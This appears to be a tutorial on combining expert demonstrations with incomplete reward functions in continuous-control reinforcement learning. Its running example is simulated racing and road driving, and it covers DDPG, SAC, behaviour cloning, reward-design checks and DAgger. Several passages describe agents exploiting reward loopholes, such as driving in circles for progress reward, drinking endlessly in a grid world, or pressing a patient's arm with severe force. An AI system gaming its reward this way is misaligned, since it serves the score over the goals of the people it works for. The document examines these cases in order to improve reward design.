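# Combining expert demonstrations with an incomplete reward in continuous-control reinforcement learning

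## Reward, demonstrations and the actor-critic method

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error, using a numerical score for each step. In continuous control, the agent's actions are real numbers, such as the torque at a robot's joint or the angle of a steering wheel. Work on continuous control usually involves walking robots, robot arms or simulated cars. Someone has to write the formula for the score, and it rarely covers everything that an expert at the task cares about. Recordings of the expert performing the task are one way to supply what the formula leaves out.

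### A car with two controls

A simulated racing car is a good running example. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) at Toyota Research Institute trained an agent to drive a simulated Lexus GT3 car around Fuji Speedway. They wanted a stand-in for the professional driver who tests changes to a car before a race.

Ten times a second the agent receives the *state*, a list of numbers that describes the situation: the car's velocities and accelerations, the present steering and pedal inputs, the car's position between the track edges, and the shape of the track over roughly the next five seconds of driving. It responds with an *action*, here two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering. The other covers both pedals, with −1 for the hardest braking in the human recordings and 0.5 for full throttle. (Values above 0.5 are also full throttle, so that the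 agent can hold the pedal flat against its stop, as people do.)

The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. A deterministic policy, written $\mu(s)$, gives one action for each state $s$. A stochastic policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives a probability distribution over actions $a$ for each state.

After each action, the simulator returns a new state and a *reward*, a number computed from a formula the engineers wrote beforehand. For the Lexus, the main term is metres of progress along the track's centre line, so a car travelling at 50 metres per second earns 5 per step. The formula subtracts penalties for leaving the track, sliding the tyres too far, and moving the controls faster than the human driver did.

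That formula is fairly careful. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the DDPG algorithm, uses a simpler one for the racing game Torcs. The agent's reward is the car's speed along the track, with a penalty of 1 for collisions. The formula has no term for smooth steering or a tidy line through a corner, so an agent that jerks the wheel back and forth for the whole lap still scores best if it is the fastest.

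Single rewards matter less than their sum. The *return* from time $t$ to the end of the episode at time $T$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Both of these papers set it to 0.99. At ten steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 90% of its face value, and a reward ten seconds away for about 37%.

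The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. It puts actions with delayed costs on one scale. Full throttle before a corner earns more metres in the next tenth of a second and a trip across the grass three seconds later, and the Q-value includes both. It also obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation. For a deterministic policy this reads

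$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s')) \,\right],$$

with $s'$ for the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over whatever chance there is in the environment. In words: the value of braking now is this step's reward plus the discounted value of wherever braking leads.

### One DDPG update

An agent with a handful of possible actions could estimate the Q-value of each and choose the action with the highest, but this does not work when actions are real-valued. Dividing the actions into a grid does not help much. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that even three settings per joint give a seven-joint arm $3^7 = 2187$ combinations, and delicate control needs a far finer grid.

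DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) avoids the search by training two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. The *critic* $Q(s,a|\theta^Q)$, with weights $\theta^Q$, estimates Q-values. The *actor* $\mu(s|\theta^\mu)$, with weights $\theta^\mu$, outputs the action directly. The algorithm also keeps slowly updated copies of both, the target networks $Q'$ and $\mu'$.

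During training, the agent adds random noise to the actor's output so that it tries actions the actor alone would not choose. It stores each step as a transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in the *replay buffer*. The buffer usually holds up to a million transitions, about 28 hours of driving at ten steps a second, and discards the oldest once it is full. The agent also updates the networks once per time step, as follows.

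1. Draw a batch of $N$ transitions at random from the replay buffer (64 in the original experiments). The randomness matters because neighbouring moments of a lap are almost identical, while the standard training methods for neural networks assume independent examples.

2. Form a target for each transition $i$ from the reward and the target networks:
$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q'\big(s_{i+1}, \mu'(s_{i+1})\big).$$
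Suppose the car earned 5 on this step and the target critic's estimate for the next state is 480. Then $y = 5 + 0.99 \times 480 = 480.2$.

3. Fit the critic by reducing its squared distance from the targets:
$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(y_i - Q(s_i, a_i|\theta^Q)\big)^2 .$$
If the critic's present estimate is 470, this nudges it up towards 480.2.

4. Move the actor along the critic's gradient:
$$\theta^\mu \leftarrow \theta^\mu + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s_i)}\; \nabla_{\theta^\mu}\mu(s_i).$$
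Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the average after it estimates the gradient of the expected return, written $J$. Each term of the average has two factors. One factor measures how the critic's estimate changes with the action, the other how the action changes with the actor's weights. If the estimate in some state rises with more throttle and falls with more steering, the actor's output there shifts towards slightly more throttle and slightly less steering. The actor never receives a correct answer, only a direction.

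5. Let the target networks creep after the learned ones:
$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta' .$$
The original value of $\tau$ was 0.001, and 0.005 is common now. At 0.005 a target network closes half of its distance to a stationary critic in about 140 updates. Without the copies, each change to the critic would also shift the targets it is supposed to fit, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning then went very poorly in many environments.

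Fitting the critic (step 3) works no matter who chose the action $a_i$, because the target needs only the reward and the next state. This is called *off-policy* learning, and it means the replay buffer can hold a human driver's laps alongside the agent's own. For this reason, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, call DDPG a natural fit for demonstration data.

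The actor's update (step 4) uses the states from the buffer but not the recorded actions $a_i$. The actor follows the critic's gradient, and the critic is fitted only to the written reward. So if that reward has no term for smoothness, the actor has no direct way to learn an expert's smooth steering, however many of the expert's laps the buffer holds.

### What TD3 and SAC change

DDPG is simple but unreliable. In Torcs, some of the five training runs learned to complete a lap, while others never learned a sensible policy. The method is still used. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), for example, sets out the same update for an underwater robot that follows pipelines. Much of the later work on demonstrations, though, starts from one of two successors to DDPG.

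The first is TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They showed that DDPG's critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. The actor moves towards actions with high estimates, including some that are high only by mistake, and the critic's training targets then spread the error to other states. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. It also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, and adds a little noise to the target action to reduce the effect of narrow spikes in the critic's estimates. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, TD3 reached an average return of about 4,370, against about 1,000 for a standard DDPG implementation.

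Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a stochastic actor. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) adds a bonus $\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))$ to each step's reward, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy (the randomness) of the policy in that state. The agent therefore keeps trying different actions wherever several score about equally well. The algorithm tunes $\alpha$ automatically and also uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Subosits and colleagues used a variant of SAC for the Lexus. As in DDPG, the critic fits the reward and the actor maximizes the critic's estimate, so the actor doesn't account for anything the reward leaves out.

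### Behaviour cloning

A *demonstration* is a recording of the states an expert encountered and the actions the expert took in them. The expert is usually a person driving a simulated car or steering a robot by remote control. A scripted controller or a trained policy can also be the expert (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

It is possible to learn from such recordings with no reward at all. This is imitation learning, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives car driving as an example of where it is useful, because a good reward for driving is hard to design. *Behaviour cloning* is the plainest version. It treats every recorded state as a question and the expert's action as the right answer, and fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning. For continuous actions and $M$ recorded pairs, the usual loss is the mean squared error:

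$$L_{BC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\| \mu(s_j|\theta^\mu) - a_j \big\|^2 .$$

Suppose the expert steered at 0.10 with the pedal at 0.50, and the actor outputs 0.13 and 0.30. The squared distance is $0.03^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.0409$, nearly all of it from the pedal. At 200 kilometres an hour, however, the expert might not consider the pedal error more serious than the steering error. Like the reward, the cloning loss is a hand-written formula with its own omissions.

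For a stochastic actor, the counterpart is $-\log \pi(a_j|s_j)$, which is small when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability. For a Gaussian policy of fixed width, this equals the same squared distance, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

Cloning is useful here because it can pick up habits that nobody would know how to put into a reward. But its loss contains no information about outcomes, so it does not distinguish an error that loses a hundredth of a second from one that sends the car into the barrier. Small mistakes can also carry the car into states that the expert never recorded. Some methods therefore combine cloning with a reward, for instance by adding the cloning loss to the actor's update.

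### Two reasons to use demonstrations

Researchers combine demonstrations with a reward for two quite different reasons, and it is easy to miss this because the algorithms look alike. Suppose that what the expert wants at each step is

$$r^{*} = r + g ,$$

where $r$ is the written reward and $g$ is everything it leaves out: the line, the smoothness, the distance kept from other cars. (Real preferences need not add up so neatly.) In some tasks $g$ is close to zero, and the only trouble is that the agent hardly ever stumbles on a reward. In others the agent finds plenty of reward, and $g$ is the problem.

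The block-stacking experiments of Nair and colleagues belong to the former group. A simulated robot arm earns a reward only when every block is within five centimetres of its place in the tower. This reward correctly specifies the goal, but random movements almost never grasp a block, so an agent on its own has nothing to learn from. DDPG with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended, had a success rate of 0% even with two blocks. With demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality, the success rate was 99% for both two and three blocks. Behaviour cloning alone achieved 65% with two blocks and 1% with three.

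In this setting the demonstrations do not have to be good, because the reward defines success and the demonstrations only guide the agent's exploration. On another of their tasks, sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet training was still about twice as fast as without them. It then makes sense to stop imitating the expert as the agent improves. Nair and colleagues switch off the imitation loss wherever the critic's estimate for the agent's own action is at least as high as for the expert's. They count it as a merit that the agent often ends up better than the demonstrator, and it is one when performance is measured by their reward.

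In the baseline Lexus, the agent trained without demonstrations had a best lap of 96.63 seconds, averaged over four training runs, compared with 98.38 for the professional. In the latter part of the lap, it also braked later and harder than the professional, slowed to a lower minimum speed in the corners and kept nearer the inside edge. These differences don't matter for setting a lap record, but they matter a good deal when the agent stands in for the driver, because the engineers want "the fastest car for the driver who will be driving it". Subosits and colleagues note that learning from demonstrations is usually meant to speed up training or improve performance, whereas they used it to make the agent drive more like the human. They kept the weight on imitation fixed throughout training, although common practice is to reduce it over time.

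Road driving gives a starker case. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a project led from the self-driving company Waymo, wrote a reward with just two terms, one for distance from other vehicles and one for distance from the road edge, and deliberately left natural driving to the demonstrations. When they trained SAC on the reward alone, the car swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only about 78% of the distance that the human driver had covered. (The reward had no term for getting anywhere.)

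More exploration eventually solves the problem of a reward that is hard to find, but it does not fix a reward with something missing. It may make matters worse, since a stronger optimiser is better at finding behaviour that scores well on $r$ and badly on $g$. When the reward is incomplete, the demonstrations are part of the objective, so their influence has to last. That influence matters most when the agent starts to outscore the expert, which is when a method designed for exploration would discard the demonstrations.

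Demonstrations are imperfect evidence about $g$. The professional's missing 1.75 seconds may be due partly to preference and partly to the limits of human reflexes, and the recordings have no labels to separate the two. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, add that people underemphasise some features of a task when it is mentally taxing or physically awkward to demonstrate, so a recording can itself be incomplete. There is also no single correct $g$ for driving. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) calls driving preferences inherently subjective, and its experiments in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 treat fast, aggressive and timid styles as separate targets. "The expert's preferences" therefore always means the preferences of the particular people who made the recordings.

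Most published methods for combining demonstrations with a reward come from work on exploration. Lu and colleagues describe three of the best known, DQfD, DDPGfD and DAPG, as ways to overcome exploration problems where the reward is sparse but known. More recent work, such as *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still recommends demonstrations for the same reason. These methods may solve exploration problems very well and still be unsuitable for an incomplete reward. Each one needs to be tested here on whether the agent still drives as the expert would want once it no longer needs the expert's help to earn reward, which most of their designers had no reason to check.

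## Checking what the written reward leaves out

Before adding demonstrations, it is worth checking whether the written reward is incomplete and what it leaves out. An agent may drive badly because its reward is bad, or because the learning algorithm has failed to maximise a good one. In the second case, rewriting the reward is wasted work.

### Why driving resists a formula

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists many properties of a drive that people care about: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Each needs a measurement, and even progress, which looks as simple as counting metres, is awkward to measure. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passenger exactly halfway gets the same average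 reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

The measurements then have to be combined into one number, although they cover things as different as distance, fuel use, fines and how often people are frightened. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a weighted sum as still the typical method. But a passenger, a taxi company, a regulator and a cyclist in the next lane would choose different weights, and the same passenger might choose differently in the rain or on the way to hospital.

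In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, reweighting the same reward terms changed how agents drove. The default reward in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gives overtaking and avoiding collisions a weight of 0.5 each. When the researchers fitted these weights to a preference for aggressive driving, they got 2.7 for overtaking and almost zero for avoiding collisions. For timid driving, they got zero for overtaking and 2.4 for avoiding collisions. Compared with agents trained on the default reward, the timid agents attempted fewer overtakes, hit fewer cars and finished further back.

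### Rewarding means instead of outcomes

Another problem is that much of the value of a drive comes at its end, and an agent that rarely arrives learns little from a reward for arriving. So designers also reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Adding a guiding signal like this to the true reward to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*.

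However, the agent maximises the sum and has no information about which part was only a hint. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues study this with a tiny grid world. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so a designer might reward drinking too. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is as high as the reward for being fed, the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode.

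Shaping can also penalize what an expert does. Knox and colleagues quote one team that trained a racing agent with a penalty for distance from the middle of the road. The team acknowledged that its cars did not take the best trajectories, partly because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track. A racing driver uses the full width of the road. In the notation $r^{*} = r + g$, the missing part $g$ then has to cancel this penalty as well as supply what $r$ omits, and demonstrations would conflict with the reward at every corner.

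There is a safe form. Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is any score for states, such as minus the distance to the destination. Over a whole drive nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero in the states that end an episode, the hints add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total is the same for every drive from the same starting point, so the hints do not change which drive scores best. A plain lane-centre penalty does not have this form, because it is subtracted at every step the car spends away from the centre and is never added back.

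### What Knox and colleagues found

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected driving venues. They tried to establish the exact reward used in ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its problem.

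They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" tests ten published rewards by comparing two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Any sensible person would choose to stay parked. The returns could be calculated for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. For example, in a 2019 reward for city driving by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns about 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10, which the car earns back in a fifth of a second.

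A reward can put those drives in the right order and still be reckless. Suppose a successful drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. With a probability $p$ of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0,$$

which gives $p = 5/6$, or five successful drives for every crash. If the route is a kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, this reward favours driving over parking for any car that crashes less often than once in 5.5 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared such figures with American accident statistics. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, and they say that road standards should not apply to it.)

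Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy collision penalty can teach an agent early in training to stay parked. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

Such rewards arise partly because people design them by trial and error. Knox and colleagues heard from eight teams about how they had designed their reward. All eight had trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward's weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. A reward designed this way suits one algorithm and one length of training, and may not suit others. Booth and colleagues found that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in the grid world, where the reward has four numbers to set. Of these experts,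 68% produced a reward that was overfitted to their own algorithm or settings, and 53% produced one whose best policy was not the intended one. The experts tended to rate each situation on its own merits, although the agent was maximising the sum of its rewards.

The crash counts cover papers from 2017 to 2020, but later reviews report many of the same weaknesses. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine designs with no comfort term and find none that adapted the reward to the driving context. Their sample shares several papers with the earlier one, so the evidence is not wholly independent. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the simulator CARLA, still reports poorly shaped rewards and experiments that try only a few handmade variants. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware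 Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has positive terms for distance, speed and finishing the route, and penalties for crashing, leaving the road and straying from the lane centre, but no term for acceleration or smooth steering.

### Three checks for style

The survey includes eight checks that a designer can run on a reward. Most concern safety or good research practice, but the checks for preference orderings, missing attributes and loopholes also show whether the reward leaves out style.

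To check preference orderings, the designer takes two drives, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, asks the expert which is better, and computes the return $G$ of each. The drive the expert prefers should have the higher return. One clear violation is enough to show a flaw in the written reward. To test for style, the designer should choose pairs that end equally well but differ in how the car is driven.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

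$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}} .$$

$P$ counts the pairs that the reward and the expert order the same way, and $Q$ the pairs they order oppositely. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ pairs that tie only for the expert. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an expert judges ten pairs with no ties, and the reward orders six the same way, reverses two and ties two. Then $\sigma = 4/\sqrt{10 \times 8} \approx 0.45$. Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged, as it should. In a study with 11 practitioners, people who could see the coefficient were 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good agents. But the coefficient only measures agreement on the pairs in the set, so if every drive brakes gently, even a coefficient of 1 doesn't show whether the reward treats hard braking as the expert would.

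To find missing attributes, the designer lists what the expert cares about and checks whether each item appears in the formula. Items that don't appear have no effect on the reward. Knox and colleagues treat a missing item as a warning rather than proof of a fault, since some omissions do no harm.

Loopholes in the reward appear only once an agent has trained. A notorious example is driving in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly. Subtler loopholes are hard to spot by eye, so Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, altering it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

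### Two ways to brake

Suppose two drives each cover 1,000 metres in 50 seconds, and in both the car slows from 24 to 12 metres per second for a roundabout. One driver brakes at 2 m/s² for six seconds. The other brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds, hard enough to throw a bag off the seat. Without discounting, which Knox and colleagues also leave out when they compare drives, a reward of one point per metre gives both drives 1,000 points. The expert prefers the gentler drive, but the reward doesn't account for how hard the car brakes, so it scores the drives equally and fails the preference check.

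The obvious fix is to add a comfort term that subtracts $w a^2$ from the reward for every second of braking at a deceleration of $a$. The gentle driver then loses $6 \times 2^2 \times w = 24w$ and the hard driver loses $2 \times 6^2 \times w = 72w$, so the gentle drive now ranks first for any positive $w$.

The example made this too easy by having both drives take the same time, when braking late normally saves time. The gentle driver needs 108 metres and six seconds to slow down. The hard driver covers the first 72 of those metres at full speed in three seconds and the last 36 in two, reaching the roundabout a second sooner. If the drives are otherwise identical, the hard driver uses that second to cover another 24 metres at cruising speed. The scores after 50 seconds are then $1000 - 24w$ for the gentle drive and $1024 - 72w$ for the hard one. They are equal at $w = 0.5$, and the hard drive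 scores higher at any lower weight.

An agent can of course brake at any rate it likes. Compared with slowing down instantly at the roundabout, braking at a rate $a$ loses $72/a$ metres and costs $12wa$ in comfort. The total is smallest at

$$a = \sqrt{6/w}.$$

A weight of 1.5 produces an agent that brakes at 2 m/s², and a weight of one sixth produces one that brakes at 6 m/s². The weight therefore determines how hard the agent brakes, but the formula gives no basis for choosing it. An engineer with recordings of an expert could measure how hard the expert brakes and calculate $w$ from that, which is a simple case of learning a reward from demonstrations.

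Even that might not be enough. With $w = 1.5$, the same calculation for a full stop from 24 m/s gives about 2.8 m/s². If the expert brakes at 2 m/s² in both situations, no single weight will reproduce that behaviour, because squared deceleration is the wrong penalty.

Published comfort terms also have flaws. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system that Knox and colleagues examined, subtracts 0.1 for any step with nonzero acceleration, however large or small. Applied to the two drives here, at ten steps a second, that penalty would take 6 points from the gentle driver and only 2 from the hard driver. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that penalties for hard braking can conflict with safety, since hard braking is sometimes necessary. None of these terms accounts for the fright that Knox and colleagues describe, when a driver brakes later than the passenger would and the passenger briefly wonders whether the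 driver has seen the hazard. That fright depends on when the braking starts as well as how hard it is.

### Scoring the expert with the agent's reward

The checks so far need pairs of drives or rely on an engineer's imagination. A more direct test is to compute the return of the expert's recorded driving under the written reward and compare it with the agent's return.

The test comes from Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, where the example is a helicopter learning to land with its engine off. The reward has to trade a smooth descent against landing on the right spot. Suppose the computer's landings look bumpier and less safe than a human pilot's. If

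$$R(T_{\text{human}}) > R(T_{\text{agent}}),$$

the reward correctly ranks the pilot's landing higher and the learning algorithm has failed to find anything as good, so the algorithm needs the work. If the pilot's landing scores the same or lower, the reward needs the work. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, put another check before this one. If the controller flies well in simulation and badly on the real aircraft, the simulator is at fault.

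For a fair comparison with a car, the recordings must contain everything the reward uses, at the same time step. The expert and the agent should start from the same state and drive for the same length of time, and the agent should drive without its exploration noise. Equal time matters because a reward of one point per metre, added up over a lap without discounting, gives every completed lap the same total, however slow it was. Printing the return term by term also helps, since the term with the largest gap is often the one the agent is exploiting.

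If the agent scores higher and the expert still objects to its driving, the reward is incomplete, and more training will not help. The Lexus at Fuji Speedway looks like such a case, since the agent beat the professional's lap time and still wasn't the stand-in that the engineers wanted. (Lap time is only a proxy for the full reward there, which also includes penalties.)

A difference between the agent's driving and the recordings is not enough to show that the written reward leaves something out. The expert also has to object after watching the agent drive. The expert might instead say that they would drive exactly that way if their reflexes allowed it. In that case, the agent's extra points reflect skill, and the reward does not need to be changed.

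If the agent scores lower, optimisation may be at fault. The algorithm may need more training or better exploration, or the reward may be too sparse to learn from. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives some idea of how often each kind of failure occurs, using rewards written by two automatic systems, Eureka and URDP, for 20 tasks with robot hands. With 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's, the agent learned almost nothing, and its return and success rate both stayed near zero. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, the agent earned a high return but failed the task. These percentages would not include an agent that completes the task in a way the expert dislikes.

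The reward may still be incomplete even if the agent scores below the expert. A low score shows only that the reward ranks this expert above this agent, and a stronger agent might find a way of driving that outscores both and that the expert would hate. The test therefore needs repeating during training, especially when the agent's return first passes the expert's, because an incomplete reward can give the same results as a complete one until then.

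### Why not just write a better reward?

Adding the missing term to an incomplete reward is often the right fix. This takes less work than collecting demonstrations and building the machinery to use them if the expert can name the fault, the simulator can measure it, and a few training runs are enough to settle the term's weight. For example, if the expert says "It brakes too hard for passengers", an engineer can add a comfort term, train agents at four or five weights, and let the expert choose among them. A written term also applies on roads where nobody has recorded demonstrations, and other people can read it and argue with it.

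Some weights have a principled source. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, based on what people would pay for it. Governments already do this for risks to life. The US Department of Transportation, for example, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for how neatly a car takes a corner.

The case for writing a better reward is weaker when the reward has many terms. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned the weights of eight prewritten terms for a simulated moon lander. Those who saw the alignment coefficient adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time. Those who didn't see it made 50 adjustments on average, and their agents landed there 20% of the time. The groups were tiny, but the task was far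 simpler than driving, and a good reward existed, since the simulator's default achieved 100%. The 2025 survey of motion planning adds that too many terms make tuning harder and can give the agent conflicting signals. The Lexus reward already included a penalty based on how fast the human driver moved the controls, but the agent still braked differently from the human.

Language models can also write the reward. In systems such as Eureka, a model proposes reward code, trains agents on it and revises it based on the results. The rewards these systems produce typically far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of these systems, with a full budget of 40 training runs per search, and examines how the resulting agents behave. On a set of humanoid-robot tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of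 the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scratching a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The only raters were two of the researchers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on whether the agent had completed the task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. An automatic system needs a signal to improve against, and the signal for naturalness is weak when even two people watching the same video agree only moderately. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also objects that a reward written by a language model usually still combines every goal into one number, using weights that are as arbitrary as those a person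 would choose.

Learning the reward from an expert's data avoids hand-tuning, but *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) cautions that this takes a large amount of high-quality data and generalises poorly. For most projects, it makes sense to add whatever the expert can name and the simulator can measure to the written reward, then score the recordings again. Demonstrations are worth the effort when the agent still outscores the expert, the expert still objects to the agent's behaviour, and nobody can describe the fault more precisely than "I wouldn't take the corner like that".

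## Deciding whether imitation alone is enough

If the written reward is incomplete, one option is to drop it and train the agent only to copy the expert. Nobody then has to choose reward weights or look for loopholes, and the agent has no incentive to give up the expert's gentle braking for a higher reward. However, imitation alone requires more from the demonstrations, because the agent can't learn through practice what happens when it brakes too late, as it could with a reward. It needs recordings of the expert recovering from such situations, which are scarce because experts rarely get into them.

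### One centimetre per step

Take a straight that the expert drove so precisely that the recordings contain almost no sideways deviation. The cloned actor has learned to follow the expert's line with a tiny steering error, which pushes the car 1 centimetre to the left at every step. Let $y_t$ be the car's distance from the line in centimetres, and ignore everything else about its motion:

$$y_{t+1} = k\,y_t + 1 .$$

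The factor $k$ depends on how the actor steers once the car is off the line. With $k = 0.9$ it steers back, removing a tenth of the deviation at each step, and the car settles 10 centimetres from the line. With $k = 1$ it doesn't respond to the deviation, and at ten steps a second the car is a metre off after ten seconds. With $k = 1.05$ it steers slightly the wrong way, and the car is 2 metres off after five seconds and 26 metres off after ten.

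All three actors have the same loss on the recordings, because they behave identically at $y = 0$ and the recordings contain almost nothing else. Recording more laps of the same precise driving would therefore not reveal which of the three actors the training had produced. *Compounding error* is the growth of small mistakes as they carry the agent into states that the expert never recorded.

### The square of the horizon

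Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner chooses a wrong action in a state drawn from the expert's driving. Let $T$ be the horizon (the number of steps), and let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost when each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

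$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the car having up to $T$ chances to make a first mistake, so the probability of making one is at most $T\epsilon$. The other arises because a mistake can take the car somewhere unfamiliar, where it may act wrongly for the rest of the run and incur a penalty of up to 1 on each of up to $T$ steps.

Suppose a lap takes 1,000 steps and the learner makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 of the expert's states. One lap in ten then contains a mistake, and each mistake can ruin up to 1,000 steps, so the bound allows an average of 100 ruined steps per lap. For a run of two laps, it allows 400. To bring that back down to 100, the error rate has to fall by a factor of four. That takes four times as many recordings if the error rate is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recordings, and sixteen times as many if it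 is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The bound describes the worst case. Some problems reach it, but a car that can return to the line will do much better.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method that collects the missing recoveries. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, works like this:

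1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy drive, and store the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

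Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the horizon. The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a single wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

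Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track where the kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned to imitate it from the game's images. Cloning did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 new labels per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

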